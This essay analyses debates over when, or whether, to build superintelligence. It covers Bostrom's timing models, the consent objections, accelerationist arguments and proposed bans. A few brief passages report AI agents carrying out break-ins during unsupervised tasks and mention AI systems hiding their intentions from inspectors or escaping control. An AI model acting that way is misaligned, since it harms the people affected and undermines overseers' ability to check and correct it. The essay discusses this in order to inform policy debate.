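The models measure how long people live and how good their lives are. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. In the paper, Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He replied to Kulveit that the wish for humanity to survive belonged in the impersonal analysis he had put off.

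That answer seems too quick, because the wish belongs to people who exist now. A woman who hopes that humanity will flourish long after her death has a preference that extinction would frustrate, and a person-affecting view could count that preference without giving any weight to people who might be born. The paper leaves such preferences out because it counts welfare instead, which is a separate choice from counting only existing people.

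Even a modest concern of this kind changes the results. Another commenter modified the timing model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% of its current value each year, this change lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to almost 20 and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

How much people care about humanity's future is disputed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought practically any politician would be appalled by a world in which everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. He also pointed out that, by the paper's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. If the gamble had failed, nobody now alive would have been born, which would not count as a loss by the paper's standard.

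Bostrom responded that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most direct way. Neither point shows that people are indifferent to extinction, and the modified model requires them to give up only a tenth of what they could gain. Bostrom also said he sees the person-affecting view as one part of a more plausible view, not as the whole truth, and thinks it useful to work out each part separately.

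### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström calls the passage that limits Bostrom's paper to existing people a "deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as merely the result of a calculation, while readers come away believing that the world should hurry. When Kulveit made a similar complaint, Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper in this way.

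Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would want the policy that is best for them under the model. He expects that most would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey for this, but if he is right, launching on their behalf would be paternalistic, and he is shocked that the paper does not discuss consent.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), which appeared before Bostrom's paper, illustrates the problem with a taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's decision about whether to release GPT-5, then its next model, and notes that the driver, unlike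 OpenAI, asks the people he would put at risk.

As an argument about risk, the example does not count against Bostrom's model. A 1% chance of losing 40 years costs each passenger nearly five months of life expectancy, so the model also implies that they shouldn't jump for the sake of five minutes. The point about permission is harder to answer. A heart patient can refuse an operation, and nobody else dies if it fails. Launching superintelligence would risk everyone's life, including the lives of healthy children and people who had said no.

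Bostrom replied to a related objection by saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can help inform that decision, whoever ought to make it. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who may act on it. Häggström accepts that giving each person a veto would in effect prohibit any large project, so he calls for democratic consent instead, and later suggested the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority could vote to launch, and the old and the sick might have good reason to vote that way.

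Häggström argues that if a 2% risk of extinction is tolerable for one new AI model, it is presumably tolerable for the next one and for those of rival companies. After 35 such releases, humanity's chance of survival would be slightly less than half. Bostrom's models have a single launch, so a risk threshold taken from them would have to cover the combined risk of all the releases.

### Whether superintelligence would save the same people

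In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a supplement to his book with Soares, Yudkowsky responds more directly to the claim that delaying superintelligence would cause people to die. He writes that this would be true, except that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people", so an early launch would not save a cancer patient. He thinks that superintelligence now or never is a false choice, and that humanity should take the time to build it properly.

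This disagreement is largely about p0, the initial risk, which can be set higher in Bostrom's model. At an initial risk of 99%, people in his model should also wait, for about 16 years if research removes 10% of the risk each year and about 36 years if it removes 1%. If research doesn't reduce the risk, they should never launch. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism can therefore accept Bostrom's calculation and still oppose building superintelligence for decades.

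Yudkowsky also argues that the sick have better options. Medical research can continue without superintelligence, and narrow AI, built for particular tasks, can speed it up. People who die in the meantime could have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine will revive them. He reasons that if superintelligence could make people immortal, it could almost certainly restore a well-preserved brain.

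Bostrom agrees that advances in slowing ageing or preserving brains would justify a longer wait. He suggests that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to postpone the launch for 50 years, since most people now alive would still be there to benefit. If everyone who died during the wait had their brains preserved, and a successful superintelligence could revive half of them, the best wait would be about 17 years instead of 9.4, assuming an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year.

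He doubts that either will help enough people soon. Longevity research has been slow, and new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing brain preservation methods work and have worked for decades, but almost nobody has signed up for them.

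## The accelerationist view that caution is the greater danger

Bostrom's models usually have humanity pause before launching superintelligence, even when he counts only people now alive. Accelerationists want AI to advance faster, and they think slowing down for safety is more dangerous than the technology. They mainly argue that delay kills people whom faster progress would have saved, that caution leads to stagnation, and that the institutions that enforce caution become tyrannical.

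If waiting to build advanced AI led to millions of deaths but left humanity's potential intact, it would be a disaster but not an existential one. Someone who thinks caution is the main existential risk has to show that it is likely to destroy that potential, and more likely to do so than superintelligence is.

### What accelerationists value

The most radical version is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supported much of the work on AI safety. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022. Its founders explained their reasoning that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

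Drawing on work by the physicist Jeremy England, some accelerationists argue that matter tends to reorganise itself to capture more energy from its surroundings, and they treat life, intelligence and capitalism as successive examples. They want to follow this "will of the universe" by helping intelligence spread to the stars. They have no particular allegiance to biological bodies and expect minds to need other kinds of hardware for the journey.

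A reader replied to the post with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but prefers to let her die, because the universe wants the nutrients in her body for younger living things. This is a good objection because people can't work out what to want from a tendency in physics. The founders need some other reason to value a universe full of intelligence. Bostrom's impersonal argument could be one, but it is also a reason to care about safety.

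Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, focuses on human prosperity. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that everything good depends on growth and that only technology can keep growth going forever. He thinks the world's population could easily reach 50 billion, and go far beyond that once people settle other planets. He also believes that a sixty-year campaign has tried to demoralise society about technology, and he lists "existential risk" as one of the campaign's names.

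Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the surveillance and data-analysis company Palantir, worries more about liberty. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he argued that people who want to limit technology could bring about global totalitarian rule, according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025).

The researcher Matthew Barnett makes the most careful case in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He gives weight to people now alive, whom AI could make far richer and healthier, and starts from a presumption in favour of innovation. But he is unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, and he is sympathetic to licences for powerful AI systems and compulsory liability insurance. In 2025 he founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Like Andreessen and Thiel,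 he now has a financial interest in faster progress, though he wrote the essay before the company existed.

### Lives lost to delay

In his manifesto, Andreessen claims that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that blocking AI that would have saved people's lives is "a form of murder". He mentions deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

Fortune (2023) published a response to Andreessen that asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in science and medicine, and what he had to say about the lives AI might end. Andreessen could fairly answer the first question by pointing out that the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have covered systems that might have helped doctors, and that a ban on superintelligence would cover one built to cure cancer.

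The lives that AI might end are a bigger problem for Andreessen's argument. If superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived, it would save about 62 million lives a year at the present rate. Delaying it by a year would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if the delay made the death of everyone one percentage point less likely, because 1% of the world's population is more than 80 million people. Andreessen would need to show that a year's delay reduces the risk by less than that.

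The word "murder" is also misleading. A government that bans superintelligence does more than fail to help the sick, since it uses force to stop people who are willing to do the work. But a government also uses force when it forbids the sale of a drug that has not yet passed its trials. Some patients die whom the drug would have saved, yet few people call the regulator a murderer, because nobody knew whether the drug was safe.

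Even if delay leads to more deaths overall, that doesn't make it an existential risk in the usual sense. The people who waited would die, as every earlier generation has, and their children could still build superintelligence. These deaths would amount to an existential catastrophe only if humanity's potential consisted of what people now alive could enjoy, a definition Bostrom mentioned in 2002 but didn't adopt. By that definition, every earlier generation has suffered an existential catastrophe too.

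### From "never" to "slower"

An accelerationist could also argue from the number of people who might live in the future. If never settling space would lose an astronomical number of potential lives, then settling it a year late seems to lose a great many as well. Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster loses more than 10^13 potential lives if the settlers are biological, and about 10^29 if they are minds running on computers. On these figures, few charities could do as much good as bringing settlement forward by one second. Bostrom remarked that this looks like a utilitarian argument for "the greatest possible urgency" in developing technology.

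Bostrom considered this accelerationist inference nineteen years before e/acc and rejected it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can realistically cause last for years or decades. He would accept a delay of ten million years to reduce risk by one percentage point, which makes sense if a settled universe would be equally good in each of a billion years, since ten million years is 1% of that time. A ten-year delay would lose only a hundred-millionth of the value, so even a tiny improvement in safety would justify it. Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should always choose safety over speed when they conflict.

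He reached a different conclusion for the person-affecting view. In 2003 he said that people who hold it should put more emphasis on speed, and in his 2026 paper he tries to work out how much.

Barnett thinks that effective altruists have relied too heavily on Bostrom's argument for safety over speed. He identifies four assumptions behind it:

- Twice as many resources are twice as good.
- Nothing important would be lost if everyone now alive died painlessly and an equally good civilisation took their place.
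- A civilisation that settles space after a long delay would be just as valuable as one that settles it soon.
- Future goods matter as much as present ones.

He finds none of these overwhelmingly convincing. He disputes the assumption that a long delay would leave the eventual civilisation just as valuable, arguing that anyone who fears that AI will have the wrong values should also fear that human values will worsen over a very long wait.

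That is a good reason not to wait a million years, but human values are unlikely to change beyond recognition during a ten-year pause. Rejecting the other assumptions can make short delays look much worse, but it also makes the distant future matter less. For example, if the value of future goods falls by 1% for each year people must wait for them, a ten-year delay reduces the future's value by about a tenth. But other galaxies are millions of light years away, and at that rate anything that happens in a million years is worth almost nothing. An accelerationist therefore can't both cite the loss of distant galaxies to show that never building superintelligence would be catastrophic and discount the future to show that building it slowly would be too.

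To reach both conclusions on the impersonal view, accelerationists need to show that slowing down makes it substantially more likely that humanity will never build superintelligence.

### Pauses that don't end

In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Legislators might ban it outright, extend a pause meant to be temporary, or let regulators tighten the rules until nobody could comply. His example of a temporary measure that lasted is Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011, which became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants.

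He expects governments to extend a pause on AI by default. If companies had to prove that their systems were safe, they might fail for decades, because the systems people fear most would hide their intentions during an inspection. Hardware would keep improving during the pause, so capabilities might jump almost overnight once it ended, and officials could give that as a reason to continue it. People who feared for their jobs or liked the world as it was might also campaign to keep the pause.

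These are good reasons to expect a pause to outlast its planned end, but Barnett's estimate covers restrictions lasting a few decades as well as permanent ones. He also lists moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the voluntary halt in 1974 to experiments combining DNA from different organisms. He considers the possibility that people under a stable world government would come to see technological standstill as natural, until some other disaster killed them, but he says he doesn't find this particularly plausible.

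Whether a pause is worth the risk that it becomes permanent depends on how much safer it makes superintelligence. Leaving other dangers aside, a pause that cut the transition risk from 20% to 10% would improve humanity's prospects unless it had more than about an 11% chance of becoming permanent. If it cut the risk only to 19%, a chance of just over 1% would make it harmful. So the stagnation argument is strongest against pauses that do little for safety.

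Other accelerationists worry about stagnation more generally. The e/acc founders call trying to keep civilisation in its present state "a recipe for catastrophic failure". Andreessen thinks that societies, like sharks, must grow or die, and that people without growth fight over what they already have until their society collapses. Thiel said in a lecture quoted in the magazine Arc that "the stagnation and the existential risks are complementary, not contradictory". He meant that fear of existential risk pushes people towards stagnation and also distracts them from it.

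This argument makes a ban on superintelligence the main existential risk only if the ban would end growth in general and the decline that followed would be irreversible. Andreessen's favourite example, the restriction of civilian nuclear power, suggests that a society can recover from excessive caution. He calls the restriction perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society during his lifetime. Yet Western countries kept growing richer without the reactors he wanted, and he says they could build them now if they decided to.

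### Safety as a route to tyranny

Thiel presents his argument about tyranny as a theory of the Antichrist. According to *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he thinks people in earlier centuries might have pictured the Antichrist as a mad scientist, but that today the Antichrist would be an administrator who promises peace and safety. Fortune (2026) quotes Thiel calling the Antichrist a "Luddite who wants to stop all science". Thiel named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples of people who serve the Antichrist. He and Sam Wolfe had written about the end of the world in an essay for the religious journal First Things (2025), and they continued in First Things (2026) with *The Pope and the Antichrist*.

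According to Lichtenberg, Thiel considers these campaigners naive rather than wicked. They want treaties, international regulations and moratoriums for good reasons, but a future ruler could take over the institutions they create. Without the theology, this is the familiar political claim that frightened people give governments powers they would normally refuse, and that governments rarely give those powers back.

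Lichtenberg objects that the religious version of the argument makes debate impossible, because nobody can discuss the details of a regulation in good faith with someone who thinks it serves the Antichrist. He also points out that Palantir benefits from light regulation. That is a reason to examine Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't show he is wrong.

The founders of e/acc make a more technical case against central control. They argue that officials know only part of what is happening in a complex society and use models too simple to predict the effects of their decisions, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy harms everything below it. The founders also cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they take to mean that a population adapts faster when its members differ more in fitness. They conclude that many competing experiments will do better than a single plan.

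Learning from failure works when failures are local. If a company makes a bad product, it goes bankrupt and its competitors learn from the mistake. But if one company's superintelligence kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from it. The accelerationist argument is therefore much stronger against controls on most other technologies than against controls on superintelligence.

Barnett thinks, with some uncertainty, that keeping a ban on AI in place for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He observes that countries have failed to eliminate tax havens, and that a country that broke the ban could gain far more than a tax haven does. More people would also become able to build the banned systems as computers get cheaper and training methods improve.

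One commenter replied that even if this were true, a pause would make global totalitarianism only slightly more likely, because people and governments would almost certainly abandon the pause first. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the twentieth century.

Neither point settles how likely a global police state is, but the commenter's reply shows that the arguments from stagnation and tyranny can undermine each other. If a ban can't last without a police state, and governments won't accept one, then the ban will end and humanity will keep its potential. Tyranny would make caution the main existential risk only if the regime was likely to cover the whole world, could never be removed, and was a greater danger than superintelligence. AI might also help a tyrant. Barnett concedes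 that this is a decent argument for preventing AI, but he thinks building a totalitarian state to stop totalitarianism would be self-defeating.

He would prefer a police state to an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but he wants strong evidence first. He recalls that between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist in the First World War, thought the West should threaten Moscow with a nuclear strike unless it accepted a world government. Russell believed this was the best way to prevent nuclear annihilation, but he later changed his mind.

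### Whether the danger is overestimated

All these arguments are more persuasive if superintelligence is fairly safe. In an earlier essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) writes that people own and control AI as they do any other technology. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* quotes his claim that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone "because it's not alive", and criticises him for making so many questionable assumptions in one sentence. A guided missile is dangerous because of what it does, even though it isn't alive.

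Barnett has better reasons for optimism. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued that human values are too complicated for programmers to specify, so a powerful machine would probably pursue the wrong ones. Barnett observed in 2023 that GPT-4 seemed to understand most of the nuances of human morality and to act on them. He saw no strong reason to expect that an AI trained to be kind and patient would have quite different motives in new situations. He thought that even an AI that escaped control would be more likely to want freedom and property than to want everyone dead.

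GPT-4 mostly answered questions, though. By summer 2026, companies were using AI systems that could act for long periods without supervision, and some of those systems had carried out the break-ins their developers acknowledged. An AI that can explain why breaking in is wrong may still do it to complete a task. These incidents are evidence against assuming an AI that behaves well in conversation will also behave well when it acts on its own, but they don't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

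Barnett's optimism also depends partly on other people's caution. He expected every relevant country to regulate AI, monitor how people train and use it, and hold bad actors liable for harm. An accelerationist who opposes such measures can't rely on his estimate of the risk.

The e/acc founders also make the danger seem smaller by counting fewer outcomes as bad. They compare fear of machine successors to an earlier species' fear of evolving into something more intelligent. They dismiss the worry that unconscious machines might take over, because they expect conscious machines to outcompete unconscious ones. They offer little evidence for this, and even if they are right, it won't reassure anyone who wants human beings to survive.

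### Political uses of the argument

Most politicians and lobbyists who oppose AI regulation make a more limited claim than accelerationists do, though they sometimes sound similar. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and warned that a new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation discouraged innovators from taking risks. That resembles the stagnation argument, but Vance was talking about economic growth and didn't claim that regulation could destroy humanity's long-term potential. Lichtenberg notes that Thiel helped pay for Vance's Senate campaign, but that doesn't show that Vance shares Thiel's views about existential risk.

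The Trump administration's national AI strategy of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, presented AI largely as a contest with other countries. The following month, Andreessen's firm and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that would stifle innovation, help China gain the lead in AI, or make it harder for the world to enjoy AI's benefits. The point about lost benefits resembles Andreessen's argument about lost lives, but the fund didn't describe caution as an existential risk.

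Thiel repeated his lectures near the Vatican in March 2026. By July, according to Lichtenberg, he had extended his argument to Pope Leo XIV, suggesting that the pope is unwittingly helping the Antichrist by being open to AI regulation.

People who worry about China usually fear that a country that stopped building AI alone would fall behind its rivals. Most of that worry would disappear if all the major powers verifiably stopped together. An accelerationist such as Thiel would be more alarmed, because a worldwide agreement would need the international institutions he fears. Others oppose a regulation because it would eliminate jobs over the next few years. They may be right, but those losses are no reason to think that humanity will never build superintelligence.

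## The view that superintelligence should be delayed but not given up

Thiel counts Yudkowsky among the people who serve the Antichrist, but Yudkowsky used to be an accelerationist. He hoped for several years to create AI as quickly as possible, before he concluded that alignment, getting an AI to pursue what people want, would take separate and difficult work. He and Soares still dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures", in which technology has transformed human life. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own.

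Some people at AI companies feel similarly torn. Cappelletti reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supports Sanders and Casar's bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong".

People who hold this view see the size of what humanity could gain as a reason for care, because a superintelligence that kills everyone destroys the good future too. A halt could become permanent, and how much of that risk is worth accepting depends on how dangerous superintelligence is now. Suppose a fifty-year halt would raise the chance of success to 80%. If the chance is 10% without the halt, the halt does more good than harm as long as the probability that it becomes permanent is below 87.5%. If the chance is already 75%, that limit is only about 6%. People who agree entirely about how bad it would be never to build superintelligence can therefore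 disagree about a pause because they disagree about the present danger.

### "Now or never"

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that "now or never" is a false choice, so the loss from never building superintelligence is not a reason to build it soon. They compare building it soon for that reason to jumping off a cliff because the altitude is uncomfortable, when there are other ways down the mountain. Their objection doesn't apply to Bostrom's timing models, in which people can launch superintelligence at any date. His disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about how long to wait.

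Their reply assumes that "later" will still be possible, and that people will use the time to make superintelligence safer. The second assumption is awkward for them because they want humanity to take the time "to do the job properly", but also urge people to give "as wide a berth as possible" to anything that could bring superintelligence even slightly closer. Much of what researchers know about AI safety comes from studying increasingly capable systems. If nobody may build such systems and research into better algorithms stops, it's hard to see how anybody would learn to make superintelligence safer.

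### Smarter people first

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people with enhanced intelligence could build superintelligence safely. They think humanity gets only one attempt, because a failed attempt would leave nobody to try again. Researchers must therefore recognise a flawed safety plan before they use it, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's view, today's researchers can't reliably do that. Much more capable people might be able to, and they could solve more of the problem through theory alone.

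One way to produce such people would be to choose among embryos created by in vitro fertilisation. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2014 paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, estimated the possible gains. If simple genetic differences account for about half of the variation in IQ, embryos from the same parents vary with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos would then be about 11.5 points above the average, and the best of a hundred about 19 points.

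Those figures assume scientists can read the relevant genes perfectly. Using the genetic predictors available in 2019, Shai Carmi's research group estimated a realistic gain of about 2.5 points. Larger gains would require repeated selection, in which scientists grow eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos' cells, combine them and select again, without waiting for each generation to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom thought that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might add a little under 65 points. IQ tests can't show what a score that high would mean, because hardly anyone has ever come near it.

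Even if the technique were ready today, the first children to benefit would need about 25 years to grow up and train, and perhaps another 15 to solve the problem. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, about 63% of the people now alive would die during those 40 years. A drug or gene therapy that improved adult brains would be quicker, but none yet exists that can turn an ordinary researcher into an exceptional one.

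Enhanced people might also be better at building dangerous AI. Many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are extremely intelligent, yet they disagree about the risk. Enhancement offers a way out of a ban only if a shortage of talent slows safety research more than it slows the race, or if the ban lasts until the safety work is finished. It would help little if the main obstacle were competition between companies and countries.

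A person can support delaying superintelligence without relying on human enhancement. A delay would also give ordinary researchers more time, and governments could allow controlled experiments on systems well below superintelligence. But if a ban stopped those experiments, people would need another way to learn, and enhancement is the main one Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

### Time to decide what to want

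Ord argues for delaying irreversible choices, and his argument would apply even if engineers knew how to make superintelligence safe. In *The Precipice*, he imagines humanity first reaching "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. People would then begin what he calls the long reflection, a period in which they work out what kind of future would be best. They would set about achieving that future only afterwards. Ordinary life, science and politics would carry on during the reflection, but people would avoid choices they could never undo.

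If a superintelligence did exactly what its makers asked and was powerful enough to prevent anybody from changing its instructions, its makers' moral mistakes might last as long as civilisation did. For example, someone who fixed the world's values forever in 1700 might have made slavery permanent.

An example shows how valuable time to think could be. Suppose people must choose between a future populated by digital minds and one populated by biological people. The biological future is worth 40. The digital one is worth 100 if digital minds are conscious and nothing if they aren't, and the two possibilities are equally likely. If people have to choose now, they should choose the digital future, which has an expected value of 50. If they can first find out whether digital minds are conscious, they have an equal chance of getting 100 or 40, for an expected value of 70. Waiting to find out is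 therefore better as long as the chance of losing everything in the meantime is below about 29%.

Ord doesn't use the long reflection to argue for a ban on AI, and it isn't a simple case for waiting. He puts security first, and a world that has given up superintelligence might still be threatened by engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Superintelligent advisers might also make the reflection faster and better. And because people are supposed to finish reflecting before they make irrevocable choices, the idea supports a ban on superintelligence only if later generations can lift it.

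### The exit terms of three proposals

Whether later generations could lift a ban depends partly on its wording. Hinton and Bengio support the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. More than 32,000 people soon signed it, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Soares also backed it, though he would have worded it differently.

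The Statement defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", so companies could still build many weaker systems. One critic thought it should also cover AGI, because anyone with a machine as capable as a person could soon have a superintelligence by running many faster copies of it. As the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes the Statement, the prohibition could end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The Statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or who would judge public support.

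The Machine Intelligence Research Institute followed in November 2025 with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would forbid anyone to train an AI system with more than 10^24 computing operations, and would stop research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing, safe AI. As "premature" in the title implies, the institute wants the halt to last only until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk. But the treaty would have no end date and no test for when that point had been reached, so members would have to agree to change the treaty to end the halt.

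The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Sanders and Casar's early summary also covered systems that only match human performance, but the bill they introduced on 23 September 2026 seems to set a higher threshold. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, and that it keeps the summary's second category, systems able to disempower humanity.

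The pause applies to other advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That threshold is low by current standards, since GPT-4 took roughly twice as many by most estimates. Stan reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. They would also need to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

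These terms depend on what officials do rather than on what scientists discover. A president who wanted to weaken the law might leave the department short of staff, as presidents have done with other agencies, but here that would prolong the pause. An administration eager to end the pause could do so quickly, even if no one had learned how to make AI safer.

| Proposal | What it bans | What would lift the ban | Who decides | Research towards a safe version |
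|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Not specified | Not specified, though a consensus would seem to need it |
| Draft treaty | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | No stated test; the aim is to wait until development is safe | Member governments | Only if it doesn't bring superintelligence closer |
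| The Act's permanent ban | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits | No stated condition; a new law could repeal it | Congress and the president | Very limited, because of the precursor rule |
| The Act's pause | Developing other advanced AI | A fully staffed department and clear rules | The new department | Yes, once the pause ends, with a charter |

The bill's precursor rule may matter more than its definition of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes the bill's list of six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including for use inside a company. The first characteristic is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call reports that others include the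 ability to deceive people or to modify the system's own functions.

Reason points out that the bill's sponsors have said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, which could still come from narrower systems.

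But the precursor rule could also block work on a safe superintelligence. Researchers studying why AI systems deceive people need deceptive systems to study, and Bostrom expects much of the most useful safety research to use highly capable AI. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders tasked the new agency with supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, so some study of them might continue. The agency's other task was to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which leaves little opportunity to learn how to make one safe.

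Some supporters of the permanent ban seem to want something less than permanent. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told Cappelletti's news agency that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Casar himself now wants a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. In a November interview that Reason cites, he said it should apply "until we have better control on the situation", which is a vague condition for ending it.

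### Conditions that may never be met

A conditional ban could last forever because nobody ever meets its conditions. Scientists might agree that a method is promising and still disagree about whether a superintelligence built with it "will" be safe. The best evidence would come from building one, which the ban forbids. The Statement also requires both scientific consensus and public support, so either the public or a determined minority of scientists could keep the ban in place after the other condition was met.

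Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, found the conditions more worrying than an unconditional ban. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had called for never building superintelligence, but he couldn't see how existing research could proceed under a rule of "until proven safe". He also thought that any practical version would require a powerful global authority. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, was surprised because he had assumed the conditions were a compromise meant to reassure people like Ball.

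Ball has a point about the practical difficulty. Someone enforcing a flat ban has to decide only what counts as superintelligence, while someone enforcing a conditional ban also has to decide which experiments may produce the evidence for lifting it and how close to superintelligence they may come. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That's a good defence of signing a short statement, but it doesn't help the legislators who must eventually write the definitions. Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice.

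Supporters of a conditional ban reply more directly that the danger remains as long as the condition is unmet. If the people who know most about superintelligence still can't agree that it would leave everyone alive, they argue, humanity shouldn't build it, even after two hundred years. On this view, the ban would become permanent only if superintelligence stayed too dangerous to build, so people would be giving up a gamble rather than a great future.

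This reply is convincing only if scientists would probably reach a consensus once a safe method existed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that researchers find a safe method within fifty years, a 60% chance of a consensus by then if they do, and a 5% chance of a mistaken consensus if they don't. If fifty years pass without a consensus, the probability that they have found a safe method falls from 50% to about 30%. The lack of consensus is therefore real evidence that no safe method has been found, but far from proof.

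Now suppose the ban has stopped most of the research that would have persuaded people, so that even a sound method would have only a 10% chance of producing a consensus. The same fifty years without agreement would lower the probability only to about 49%. The unmet condition would then be almost no evidence about the danger, because scientists would probably have failed to agree either way.

People who want to delay superintelligence without giving it up therefore have a strong reason to protect safety research while the ban lasts. They could also make the conditions for ending the ban easier to judge, for example by naming a body to estimate the risk and stating in advance how low it must be. Later generations would then know what they had to achieve. A numerical limit would not end the disagreement, since launching at a risk of 15% or more is often the best choice in Bostrom's models for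 people now alive, while many supporters of the Statement would want the risk to be far lower.

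## The view that humanity should never build superintelligence

No numerical limit on risk would satisfy people who think humanity should never build superintelligence. They hold this view for two main reasons. Some believe nobody could ever make such a machine safe. Others think people would be worse off even with a safe one, because machines would do the thinking and deciding that give human lives much of their meaning.

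### Joy's argument for relinquishment

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in 2000. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (machinery at the scale of molecules) and robotics, and expected computers to be powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030. Building a nuclear weapon had taken rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought the new technologies would need only knowledge, which anyone can copy. He also thought their products might replicate themselves.

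Joy reached his conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. If people fled into space, most of humanity would stay behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. Defences might be as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would work like an immune system for the living world, but Joy feared that it would attack what it was meant to protect. He was left with relinquishment, by which he meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He gave no conditions for starting again. A temporary halt would only have postponed the danger he described, since nobody can take knowledge back once it has spread.

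Joy's account of the atomic bomb also counts against Bostrom's advice to develop superintelligence quickly and pause just before using it fully. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Hitler might get a bomb. When Germany surrendered, some of the physicists thought the work should perhaps stop, but the first test was close and the project went on. Joy concluded that people who wait until the last moment to refuse a technology may no longer be able to.

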